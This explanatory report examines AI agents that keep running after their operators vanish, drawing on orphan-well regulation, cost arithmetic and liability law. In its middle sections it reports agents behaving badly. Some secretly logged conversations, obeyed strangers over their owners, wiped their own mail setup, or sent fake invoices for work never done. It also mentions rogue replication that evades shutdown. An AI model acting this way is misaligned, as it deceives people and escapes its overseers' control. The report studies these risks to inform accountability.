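# Responsibility for AI agents that keep running after their operators disappear

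## What is an orphaned AI agent, and why compare it with an abandoned well?

An orphaned AI agent is software that keeps working, or could start working again, after the person or company behind it has gone. Businesses and individuals use AI agents to answer customers, place orders, trade and write code. Many of these agents run on rented computers that keep running whether or not anyone is watching. When a company closes or an owner dies, an agent does not stop by itself unless somebody built it to. If it then does damage, the loss may fall on a stranger who never dealt with the owner. Oil, gas and mining have had a similar problem since the nineteenth century, because companies have often vanished before sealing their wells or restoring their pits. Governments have tried to make these industries pay for the cleanup through deposits, guarantees, claims on earlier owners and industry-wide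 levies, with mixed results.

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, use the term more broadly, to cover drones and robots as well as software, and to include agents created by other agents, such as copies an agent makes of itself. Copies matter here because one may keep running after the owner has switched off the original.

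For example, a small online furniture shop might use an agent to handle customer messages. The agent reads complaints, looks up orders and can issue refunds. The shop is the operator because it deployed the agent, pays for it and set its task. The shop rents the underlying AI model from a model provider, and the agent sends the provider a request each time it has to make a decision. The agent's own program runs on the computers of a host, which charges the shop's card every month. The agent needs credentials to use anything outside its own program. These are the keys, tokens and passwords that let it into the shop's mailbox, order records and payment account.

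Now the shop fails. The owner lays off the staff, hands back the lease and stops reading email, and nobody remembers the agent. Its hosting is paid for until the end of the quarter, its credentials still work, and customers keep writing in about missing sofas. The agent keeps promising refunds, and perhaps pays some of them out of money that ought to go to the shop's creditors. It is now an orphaned agent, meaning one that is still running, or still able to run, with no operator who is both reachable and in charge of it. An agent is also orphaned if its owner can be reached but has lost the password, or if an anonymous owner still holds the keys but can't be reached.

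### Three ways to lose an operator

The shop's agent lost its operator because the company closed. In a formal bankruptcy, a trustee or liquidator usually takes over and has the legal power to shut the agent down, if they know it exists. The list of assets will include the delivery van and the unsold stock, but a small monthly subscription to an AI service is easy to miss. Once the company dissolves, there is usually nobody left with the authority to instruct the host.

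Individuals can leave agents behind too. When the owner of an ordinary account dies, the heirs can write to the host and enclose a death certificate. An on-chain agent has no such host, because it holds its own cryptocurrency wallet and relies on blockchain networks that no single party controls. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes how such an agent can lose its owner. A person may die or lose the seed phrase, the string of words that unlocks the wallet, or the members of a group that governs itself by online vote may stop participating. The blockchain does not record any of this. The agent keeps trading and paying its bills, but the owner is no longer there to watch for changes in its behaviour and correct them. If its money runs out, it freezes, and anyone can restart it, even decades later, by sending funds to the wallet.

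Their paper is speculative design, built around an invented technical standard dated 2035. It explores what the infrastructure allows but doesn't show that ownerless agents are common. They do cite one real system, Spore.fun, whose agents hold their own wallets and issue tokens to cover their costs. The problem can also arise without a blockchain. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay its own server bills, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone.

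In office software, the word "orphaned" has a milder sense. Microsoft uses it for an agent whose owner has left the organisation or changed roles. The organisation still exists, and its administrators can block the agent, delete it or give it a new owner, although Microsoft supports changing the owner only for shared agents made with two of its tools. A resignation produces some paperwork, but there may be none when a team drops a project or forgets about an agent.

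When an organisation loses track of its agent, there is still a party who can pay, unlike when an owner has died or a company has dissolved. Customers who lose money can sue the organisation and regulators can fine it, so it has a reason to look for the agent. It needs a good inventory but little outside money. This holds even in the extreme case that Reid and colleagues call rogue replication, where an agent copies itself and evades shutdown. The organisation believes it has retired those copies, but their actions remain attributable to it. However, the organisation may not stay solvent. If it goes bankrupt two years after forgetting an agent, the liquidator takes on an agent that nobody has listed.

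### What the Australian report leaves open

The report by Reid and colleagues is one of the few government publications to name the harder cases. Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote it for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026. Most of it concerns organisations whose agents deal with one another. Near the end, in a list of matters outside the report's scope, Reid and colleagues note that current law traces harm back to a principal, the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, and that victims seek a remedy from that principal. This does not work when an agent has no accountable principal, either because someone set it up to act on its own behalf or because it "outlives or is detached from its human principal".

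The paper puts this under legal personhood, which concerns whether the law should recognise an agent as an entity in its own right, and leaves it to legal scholars and lawmakers. The passage is short and commits the Australian government to nothing. Personhood is also a debatable heading. Even if a court recognised the furniture shop's agent as a legal person, the customer with the missing sofa would be no better off unless the agent had money of its own.

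Leibo and colleagues address that difficulty by borrowing from maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that a court might seize an agent's operating funds in the same way. Hu and Fangting prefer the law on animals, under which an owner is responsible for harm done by a domestic animal, while everyone bears the harm done by a feral one. Both comparisons are useful, but neither involves setting money aside in advance. A ship is usually worth selling, but an agent with an empty account has no funds to seize. Regulators of wells and mines try to secure the money while the company still has some, which is the main reason to study their approach.

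### The life of a well and of a mine

The Commonwealth's *Oil and Gas Decommissioning Toolkit*, a guide for governments, divides a petroleum project into four stages: exploration, development, production and decommissioning. Money goes out during the first two, comes in during production and goes out again during decommissioning. Oil and gas fields generally last 15 to 30 years from first oil to abandonment, and the largest can produce for 50 years or more, according to Planète Énergies' *The Life Cycle of Oil and Gas Fields* (2015), an oil-industry education page.

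A new well commonly flows under the natural pressure of the reservoir. As the pressure falls, the company has to lift the oil by artificial means, and output declines. As many as 800,000 American wells are now marginal, meaning they yield less than the equivalent of 15 barrels of oil a day, according to the National Academies' *Technologies and Practices for Plugging and Remediating Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). An owner can also "shut in" a well, pausing production in case prices recover. In the proceedings of an earlier National Academies workshop, *Infrastructure Inventories, Environmental Restoration, and Management*, the economist Alan Krupnick explained that companies put off permanent closure because it is expensive and they want the option of returning. A well can stay shut in for years, with less protection against leaks than a properly closed one.

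Decommissioning means closing a site safely at the end of its life. For a well, a crew sets cement plugs in the hole so that oil, gas and salty water cannot reach the surface or seep into drinking water, and then clears the equipment and restores the land. The National Academies put the median cost in the United States at $20,000 to $76,000 a well, with some deep and complex ones above $1 million. The work brings in no revenue. (The vocabulary can mislead: the industry calls a well that has gone through all this "plugged and abandoned", so an abandoned well may be a perfectly safe one.)

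An orphan well is an unplugged well with no known or solvent owner. The National Academies use an estimate of just under 118,000 documented orphan wells in the United States. For federal and tribal land, the Department of the Interior's *Definitions* set a test similar to the one for agents: the well must be out of use, and either nobody can locate an operator or the operator is unable to plug the well and clean up the site. An "idled well", a separate term, is one that has been unused for at least four years and has no expected future use. It may still have a solvent owner, so it is a closer match for an agent whose company still exists but has forgotten it.

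A mine goes through similar stages on a larger scale. Geologists find the ore, then the company digs a pit or sinks shafts and extracts the ore for years or decades. By the end, the site holds heaps of waste rock and ponds of tailings, the fine wet residue left after processing. Closing the mine involves sealing shafts, reshaping slopes, covering the waste and replanting. At a surface coal mine, the company can do part of this during mining by filling in old pits as it digs new ones. Water is often the hardest part. Rain and air react with sulphur-bearing rock to make acid, which can drain from a site long after mining ends, and some closed mines need water treatment indefinitely.

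### Bonds, sureties and the order of payment

A well has to be plugged after it stops earning money, so regulators ask companies for money or a guarantee in advance, called financial assurance. A common form is the bond. Suppose plugging a well will cost $50,000 and the company lodges a cash bond for that amount before it drills. The company gets the money back once it plugs the well, but if it walks away, the regulator uses the money to hire a crew. Few companies want to leave cash idle for twenty years, so many go to a surety, usually an insurer, which guarantees the bond for a fee. If the company doesn't plug the well, the surety pays and then seeks repayment from the company. Unlike an ordinary insurer, which expects to bear the losses it covers, a surety hopes to bear none, so it has good reason to examine a company's finances before signing.

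The size of the bond matters as much as its existence. A company that abandons the $50,000 job and forfeits a $50,000 cash bond saves nothing, but with a $10,000 bond it saves $40,000. In practice, many bonds have been too small.

All of these arrangements exist because a well produces its benefits long before anyone has to pay to close it, and by then the owner who received those benefits may be gone. The owner may have gone bankrupt or sold the well. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of research by three economists, reports that 8 percent of wells in the four states it covers change operators in a typical year. That is about one transfer every 13 years for the average well, so there is a good chance that the company that drilled a well won't be the one that has to plug it.

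The furniture shop's agent follows the same sequence. It saves the shop wages from its first week. Shutting it down properly means cancelling its credentials, closing the accounts with the host and the model provider, settling open refund requests and deleting customers' data. This may take only an afternoon, but it has to be done when the owner is laying off staff and has nothing to gain from doing it well. If the owner skips it, other people bear the consequences.

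Unlike an abandoned well, though, an orphaned agent can do harm while working properly. Gas, oil and brine escape from an unplugged well when its steel corrodes and its barriers fail, and the well stays where it is. In 2021, gas from old wells caused an explosion in Wheatley, Ontario, that injured 20 people, according to the National Academies. An orphaned agent with working credentials can send messages, spend money and make promises to people who had no connection with its owner, even if nothing in it has broken. Hu and Fangting make this point with free-ranging cats, which kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States because they are still good hunters. The shop's agent would do harm in much the same way, by continuing to approve refunds that nobody is left to pay.

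## How can an agent keep running with nobody in charge?

The furniture shop's agent can keep approving refunds only while something starts it, a model responds to its requests, a computer runs its program, its credentials work, and somebody pays the bills. The owner set all of this up before leaving, and most of it continues without further attention. Several companies supply the parts, and the shop looks like an ordinary customer to each of them until a payment fails.

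### The five things an agent needs

Agents work in bursts, and each burst needs an event to trigger it. For the shop's agent, the trigger is an email from a customer. The agent goes quiet as people give up on their sofas, but a single late complaint will start it again. Other agents run on a schedule. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 of six agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects an AI model to email, chat, files and a scheduler. By default, OpenClaw prompts the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, and owners can add jobs for fixed times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. These timers keep starting the agent for as long as the computer they run on keeps running.

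The model is often the part of an agent that its owner controls least, because the model provider can refuse requests. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent using Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, kept breaking off with an "unknown error" when a researcher asked about politically sensitive news, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Providers also retire old models, often within a couple of years. An agent that calls a retired model may get only error messages until somebody changes its model setting, and an orphaned agent has nobody to do that. An open-weight model has no such end date, because no provider can withdraw files already on someone's computer.

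The computer an agent runs on also needs maintenance. Shapira and colleagues gave each agent a rented virtual machine that ran day and night, with storage that survived restarts. One researcher emailed the agents a file of about 10 megabytes more than ten times, and the mail server stopped working. At the same researcher's request, the agents were also keeping a growing record of their conversations, without telling their owner. An owner can clear a full disk in minutes, but an orphaned machine has nobody to do it. If the host suspends the account for non-payment, the agent stops, although the host may keep the agent's files for a while in case someone pays the bill.

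A login session may last a few hours, while some keys work until somebody cancels them. An agent can lose one of these credentials and keep running. If the shop's agent loses access to the order records but keeps the mailbox, it can still write to customers but can't check what they bought. That may be worse than a complete breakdown, because customers have no reason to doubt the replies.

An agent stops when it loses any one of the five things it needs, so a large balance does not guarantee that it will keep running for long. Money is still the easiest of the five to calculate, and an agent that runs out of it will usually lose its model and its computer as well.

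### How long the money lasts

Suppose an agent has a certain balance, a steady daily cost and a steady daily income. Then:

days left = balance / (daily cost − daily income)

Suppose an agent has $500, spends $4 a day on its model and hosting, and earns $1 a day. It loses $3 a day, so it lasts about 167 days. With no income, it would last 125 days. If it earned at least $4 every day, the money would never run out.

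When an agent's income is close to its costs, a small increase in income lets it run much longer. Raising income from $1 to $3 a day extends the 167 days to 500, and raising it to $3.90 extends them to 5,000, or nearly 14 years. An agent can therefore lose money every day and still keep running for a decade after its owner disappears. An agent that mostly sits idle on a service that charges only for use costs almost nothing, so a few dollars may keep it available for years.

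An agent's income will probably vary from day to day, particularly if it trades. If income only equals cost on average, a long enough run of bad days will eventually empty the account. A small average surplus still leaves some risk. If daily results are independent, the chance of ever running out is roughly e^(−2mB/s²), where B is the balance, m is the average daily surplus and s is the standard deviation of the daily result. With a balance of $500, an average surplus of $1 a day and a standard deviation of $20, the agent has about an 8 percent chance of ever running out.

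An agent's costs can also jump. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose owner asked it to scan a hobbyist network. The agent rented five large servers from Amazon Web Services and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours, which Amazon later cut to $1,894. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. At $6,531 a day, the $500 in the example would run out in under two hours.

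### Four places where an owner might leave an agent

Where the agent runs largely determines which of the five things fails first. The durations here are rough estimates based on who pays the bills.

| Setting | Who pays once the operator has gone | What probably stops the agent | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account on a company card | The company's bank account, until someone closes it | A failed payment | Weeks to months |
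| Inside a large firm | The firm, as part of a much larger bill | An audit, or a change in a connected system | Years |
| Open-weight model on a private machine | Whoever pays for the electricity | Someone unplugging it, or a hardware fault | Months to years |
| On-chain agent with its own wallet | The wallet | An empty wallet | Anything from days to no fixed limit |

The furniture shop's agent belongs in the top row. Payments for the services it uses may fail at different times. If the card payment to the model provider bounces while the hosting is still prepaid, the program keeps collecting customers' emails but can't answer them. A liquidator who cancels the company card to save money may switch off an agent without learning that it existed.

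In a large firm, nobody notices what one idle agent costs. The best figures on such agents come from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76 percent of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44 percent had not run for 180. About a quarter of the dormant agents would still start if someone outside the organisation sent a request to the right web address, because they could not check who had sent it. Of all the agents, 19 percent held keys or tokens that never expired, and 70 percent were connected to at least one sensitive service, such as cloud storage. Tal Baron, who runs Arrakis, said that nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them.

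Arrakis has a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers may not be typical. Some agents run only once a quarter, so 60 days of inactivity can be normal, and the 180-day figure is more informative. Even that figure doesn't measure how many agents have lost their owners, because it may include idle agents with attentive owners and miss busy agents with none. The survey does show that many agents stay switched on, with their access intact, for months after anyone last used them.

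An agent that runs an open-weight model on a private computer needs neither a host nor a model provider. Its main cost is electricity. A computer that draws 100 watts on average uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs 36 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The operator's widow or landlord could pay that for years without asking what the computer does. The agent is more likely to stop because somebody cancels the broadband, clears out the room or unplugs the computer than because the electricity bill goes unpaid. It still needs outside credentials to do anything beyond that computer.

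For an on-chain agent, the formula applies almost literally, since there is no card to cancel and no household bill. Hu and Fangting explain that this is possible because decentralised networks sell computing and access to models through automatic contracts, and secure hardware can create an agent's keys and seal them so that even the person who deployed it can't take them out. Their main real example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents run social-media accounts and create successor agents. They cite a study of the system that recorded both survival and extinction under market pressure, and found that the successors' behaviour diverged. Self-funding therefore works for some agents, at least for a time. But Spore.fun's agents depend on people wanting to buy their tokens, and a single experiment can't show how often an ordinary agent could fund itself.

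### What agents do when nobody is watching

An agent can keep running without doing anything. Shapira and colleagues tried four times to get their agents stuck in endless activity. The first time, a researcher asked an agent to keep checking its files until nothing changed, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. The second time, the agent started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. The third time, the researchers set two agents talking to each other. One mistook its own messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code, but it recognized the mistake in about six minutes.

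The last attempt ran much longer. A researcher who owned neither of the two agents told them to reply to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days. Without being asked, they began designing a system for coordinating agents, and one of them set up a scheduled job to check for the other's messages indefinitely. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers charge. At common prices, that probably costs no more than a few dollars, too little for most owners to notice on a bill.

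These agents' owners were still present, however, and people started most of what the agents did. Scheduled jobs often failed because of software faults. Even after an update fixed some of those faults, the agents rarely gave themselves new work and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions. Many agents of this kind would probably sit idle if their owners disappeared.

Agents with nobody in charge might also break. A researcher asked one agent to keep a secret, and the agent wiped its own email setup to protect the secret. Its owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. Without an owner, the agent would have lost its mailbox permanently.

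More worryingly, the agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the request didn't look obviously harmful. One handed over a list of 124 emails. In another case, an agent agreed to leave a chat server after a researcher pressed it for over an hour, and its owner reversed the decision with one message. An orphaned agent has no owner to step in, so whoever writes to it most persistently may end up directing it. The Arrakis survey found dormant agents that outsiders can start. These are possible targets, though Arrakis did not test whether strangers could also steer them.

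### Agents that have to earn their keep

An agent with no owner to top up its account has to earn money or eventually stop. iLands, a platform where people create agents and leave them to find paid work, has tried this on a large scale. The journalist Ernie Smith (2026) shared figures from its founder, Kaixin Tang. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 credits, each worth about a tenth of a cent of computing, and the average agent spends about 230 a day. Without income, a new agent spending at that rate would last 13 to 43 days. An agent that runs out of credits pauses but can recover.

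In September 2026 only 173 of more than 27,000 agents had run out of money, but Tang said that the company was covering much of the cost itself. The agents' emails suggest that they struggled to earn money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes one from an agent called Yun, which had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and had received no orders in 26 days. Others offered to check facts for $20 or to point out small errors in out-of-print maps, according to *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026). Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who writes about AI consciousness, received about 40 such emails in a week. Tang apologised to him and said that neither the platform nor any person had directed the agents to send them. *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are at Making Money* (Koebler, 2026) reports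 that by December the agents were pitching articles about how nobody would pay them.

A few agents did make a sale. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying an essay from one. At Tang's rates, $8 covers about 35 days of average spending. iLands' own site, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, advertises an agent that licensed two songs for $100, enough for more than a year. The company picked that example from 77,508 active agents, so it is hardly typical. Still, an agent that costs 23 cents a day to run needs very few sales to keep going, although the cost may stay that low only while iLands pays part of the bill.

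Kudzu, another agent meant to make money, failed to do so despite its computing costs, according to ClawBeat's *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (2026), a short summary of a 404 Media article with the same title. The summary gives no amounts, so the case adds little beyond another example of an agent failing to make money.

Two tests with stronger models and real money went no better. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, and using the models had cost about $2,800. That averages $133 a day per agent, so $300 would have lasted little more than two days. Almost every agent spent most of its time paused, one for over 40 hours at a stretch. Another, which ran on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431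 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. If the agent had been an orphan, nobody would have been there to cancel them, and some recipients might have paid.

Andon Labs, a research group, ran a similar test at the end of November 2026 with some of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses, which started with $1,000 each, lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. At that rate, each of its businesses would run out of money about 36 days after starting. Both tests were very short, and few human businesses turn a profit in their first three days either. Still, an orphaned agent with a few hundred dollars doesn't have long to find customers.

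### Which orphans are common now?

Forgotten agents inside working organisations are probably the most common kind by a wide margin. The Arrakis figures point that way despite their flaws, and they are believable because an idle agent costs almost nothing to keep and takes some effort to remove. Most of these agents normally do no harm, and the firm that forgot them can still pay for any harm they cause.

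Agents probably also often keep running after a company fails or an owner dies, because small businesses close all the time and many now use agents. This is an inference, since there is no count of these agents like the state lists of orphan wells. Most of those in cloud accounts should stop within months, when a payment fails. Those on private machines could last longer, but there are probably fewer of them, because running a model at home is harder than renting one.

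Ownerless agents that fund themselves indefinitely still appear to be rare. Spore.fun shows that the infrastructure for them exists, but the iLands emails and the two business tests suggest that most agents would run out of money first. Agents that spread by copying themselves also seem rare, although Anthropic reported in October 2026, in work cited by Blycha and colleagues, that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre.

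Self-funding agents could become more common even if they get no better at earning money, because cheaper computing would also let them run longer. If the daily cost in the $500 example fell from $4 to $2, the agent would last 500 days instead of 167 while still earning only $1 a day. If the cost fell to $1 a day, the agent's earnings would cover it and the $500 would never run out.

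## Who is legally responsible once the operator is gone?

A person who loses money to an AI agent would usually sue its operator. If the operator is gone, the victim may still have a claim against a dissolved company, a dead owner's estate or the maker of the software, but the agent can keep running after the deadlines for all of these claims have passed.

### While the operator still exists

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's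 Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for itself. He called that "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

Air Canada lost under ordinary negligence law because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The same law suits orphaned agents fairly well. Leaving an agent running with working credentials and no supervision also looks careless, so a court could find the operator negligent for walking away, even if it had set the agent up properly. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but none of Rivers's reasoning was specific to airlines or to Canada.

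California has since put part of that reasoning into a statute. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously, according to the text in *California AB 316* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online collection of AI laws. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that the bill might create strict liability, meaning liability without fault. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected that reading in its bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), and described the bill as removing a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California. The committee's reading is more convincing, because the final text still lets defendants dispute causation, deny that the harm was foreseeable and blame somebody else.

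Those remaining defences matter more once the operator has gone. Suppose the furniture shop's agent repeatedly sends a customer abusive messages after the shop closes, and the customer sues the model provider. AB 316 prevents the provider from blaming the agent. But the provider can argue that it could not have foreseen that the shop would leave the agent running, and that the shop was mostly at fault. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for distress. If a jury assigns 80 percent of the fault to the vanished shop and the rest to the provider, the provider owes only 20 percent of those damages.

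### When a company dissolves or an owner dies

Dissolution ends a company's legal existence, but usually not immediately. Under section 278 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a dissolved corporation continues to exist for three years so that it can sue and be sued, and a court can extend the period. In the United Kingdom, the company ceases to exist immediately, and under the Companies Act 2006 a claimant generally has to ask a court to restore it before suing.

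| Who has gone | How long a claimant has | What the claimant can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Three years from dissolution, unless a court extends it | The company's remaining assets and, within limits, what it paid out to shareholders |
| California corporation | Up to four years from dissolution to sue the shareholders | Undistributed assets, insurance, and what the shareholders received |
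| UK company | Six years to apply for restoration, with no deadline for personal injury claims | The restored company's assets and any insurance |
| Individual in England | The ordinary time limit for the type of claim | The estate |
| Individual in California | Generally one year from the death | The estate |

Once a British court restores a company, the law treats it as if it had never dissolved. A claim can therefore cover harm that the company's AI agent did while the company was dissolved. Restoration does not provide money to pay the claim, though, so it is mainly useful when some asset has turned up. If the company had liability insurance, the claimant can usually sue the insurer directly without restoring the company.

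Section 281 of Delaware's law also normally requires a dissolving company to provide for claims that, based on facts it knows, are likely to arise within ten years. This resembles the idea behind a clean-up bond, but it does little about forgotten agents, because directors who don't remember an agent won't know to set money aside for it.

In the UK, whatever a dissolved company still owned passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. For the furniture shop, this would include the bank balance, any rights in the agent's code and probably the unused weeks of prepaid hosting. The state could therefore own an agent that is still promising refunds. The Crown takes the company's property and rights but not its debts. It can also disclaim anything it doesn't want, and the law then treats that property as never having passed to it. Officials have no duty to look for an agent. However,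 government guidance warns company owners that the business bank account will be frozen, which would probably stop the agent before any official heard of it.

A company that goes through bankruptcy before it is dissolved has a trustee or liquidator, who may be able to abandon worthless or burdensome property. Many small companies never go through bankruptcy. Their owners file a form to dissolve the company, or stop filing forms until the registrar strikes it off, and no outsider reviews its subscriptions.

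Death is simpler in principle, because an estate replaces the person. In England, the Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934 lets a victim claim against the estate even if the dead person's carelessness causes damage only after the death. The court treats the damage as if it had happened while the person was alive. If an owner carelessly left a trading agent running, the heirs could therefore have to pay for the damage, up to the value of what they inherit. California has a similar rule, but its one-year deadline runs from the death, even for claims that have not yet arisen. If an agent first does damage 18 months after its owner dies, the victim is probably too late. An executor who knew about the agent and left it running might be personally negligent, but many executors would not know about it.

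All of these routes require the victim to find out who deployed the agent, since otherwise they can't identify a company to restore or an estate to claim against.

### Claims against the maker in the European Union

A victim who cannot reach the operator may have a better chance of getting compensation from the company that made the software. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software without proof of fault, as they already are for defective physical goods. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, state that AI systems count as software and their providers as manufacturers, and that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable (*Directive on liability for defective products*,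 2024).

Under Article 8, the victim can seek compensation from both the manufacturer of the whole product and the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too. A distributor becomes liable if it is asked to identify one of these parties in the EU or its own supplier and does not do so within a month. The same rule applies to certain online marketplaces.

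How much this helps depends on who built the agent. If the furniture shop bought a finished agent from a software company, that company is the manufacturer and the shop's closure does not affect the claim. If the shop assembled the agent itself, the shop may be the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. With the shop gone, the victim could still pursue the model provider as the maker of a component, but would have to show that the model was defective and that this made the agent defective.

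The directive also does not cover pure economic loss, such as a refund that never arrives, which is the kind of loss an office agent is most likely to cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the destruction of data, with exclusions for property and data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a supplier that ships goods on the agent's order cannot use it to recover its loss. The customer and the supplier may have claims under contract or negligence law, but mainly against the shop that has gone.

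A victim whose damage qualifies must then show that the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the recitals list its expected lifespan as a relevant circumstance. A claimant could reasonably argue that an agent should stop after a year without supervision, and that the lack of an automatic shutdown is therefore a defect. The manufacturer would answer that the agent worked as designed and that switching it off was the customer's job. That answer is weaker if the manufacturer could still have updated the agent, because the manufacturer then remains responsible for a lack of updates needed for safety.

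Liability also has gaps for old agents and free software. Products put on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. For newer products, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product first goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the period, and under the recitals an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. This may cover an open-weight model published by a volunteer, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable if the model makes that product defective.

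The end of Article 8 covers the situation most relevant to orphaned agents. Where victims go unpaid because the liable parties "are insolvent or have ceased to exist", or because nobody is liable, member states may use existing compensation schemes for particular sectors or create new ones, preferably without public money. The European Union has recognised that liability fails when the defendant disappears, but it has not required any state to act. A state that set up such a scheme for software would also have to decide which companies should pay into it.

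### Could somebody else become the owner?

Another approach is to find the agent a new owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the law professor Frank Fagan applies two old rules of property law. Under accession, the owner of a thing also owns what is closely connected to it, so a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. Under first possession, an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes control of it first, so a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it.

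Fagan applies accession when the agent has a traceable creator. He imagines a company, Parent, Inc., that builds an agent to find gaps between existing patents and instructs it to generate profit. Without telling anyone, the agent sets up a separate business selling medical software based on its discoveries. Fagan would give that business to Parent because all of its value depends on what Parent built, and because companies would invest less in such agents if they lost whatever the agents produced. He thinks a court could also make Parent strictly liable for the harm.

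Ownership of an untraceable agent depends on where it runs. An agent on a company's private server goes to that company, which can at least turn the machine off. For an agent on a large cloud service, Fagan prefers first possession, under which the first person to gain decrypted access would become the owner. He reasons that a host like Amazon has no more reason than anyone else to look after a stranger's software. In a footnote, he applies the same rule to an agent that nobody can trace because its creator has dissolved. British law instead gives a dissolved company's property to the Crown at once. Fagan sees no advantage in that kind of default, because officials control nothing until somebody secures the agent, and their claim discourages others from trying.

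His rules would probably work for an agent worth owning. Much of the article is about tax, and his recurring example is an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions after everyone has forgotten who owns it. Somebody would want to own that newsletter, so the tax authority would have a person to bill.

The furniture shop's agent is another matter. A rational person claims an agent only if

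value of the agent + bounty > cost of capture + liabilities that come with it

Suppose the agent controls $500, breaking into it costs $300, and customers are owed $1,000 in refunds. A new owner who had to pay the refunds would lose $800, so nobody would claim the agent. If the law let the new owner keep the money without owing the refunds, they would gain $200, but the customers would get nothing and the agent might go on writing to them. Fagan wants an owner who can bear the agent's liabilities, but this leaves open whether those include harm from before the capture.

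Under first possession, people would therefore tend to claim profitable agents and leave harmful ones unclaimed. Fagan anticipates part of this problem and proposes that governments or charities subsidize capture where it costs more than it brings in. For malicious agents that hide on the internet, he proposes bounties for whoever captures or eliminates them first. In the example, a bounty of a little over $800 would be enough. It would be worth paying if the agent would otherwise do more damage than the bounty costs, but the public or a charity would then bear a cost that the shop left behind.

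Bounties have a worse problem when the agent's creator is hiding. A creator who kept a copy of the key can gain decrypted access more easily than anyone else, so a dishonest one could release a harmful agent, wait for a bounty, and "capture" the agent with almost no effort. A government could demand proof that the hunter had no link to the agent, but the bounty scheme exists because nobody can trace such links.

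Software also differs from a wild animal in that it can exist in many copies. A programmer who decrypts one copy of an agent may own it while others keep running, so a sensible bounty would have to depend on evidence that the harm had stopped. The programmer would also need legal protection, because breaking into someone else's cloud account is a crime in the United States. Fagan accepts that the law would have to change to allow captures.

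### Software that nobody can own

Fagan's rules depend on an agent being something a person can own. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that some software can't be owned, at least under one statute. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't follow individual payments. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that act automatically when someone sends them a transaction.

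The developers uploaded Tornado Cash in 2019 and could at first change its main contracts. They permanently gave up that power in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and since then nobody has been able to change or delete those contracts. North Korean hackers used the service to launder stolen money. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, and six users sued the Treasury.

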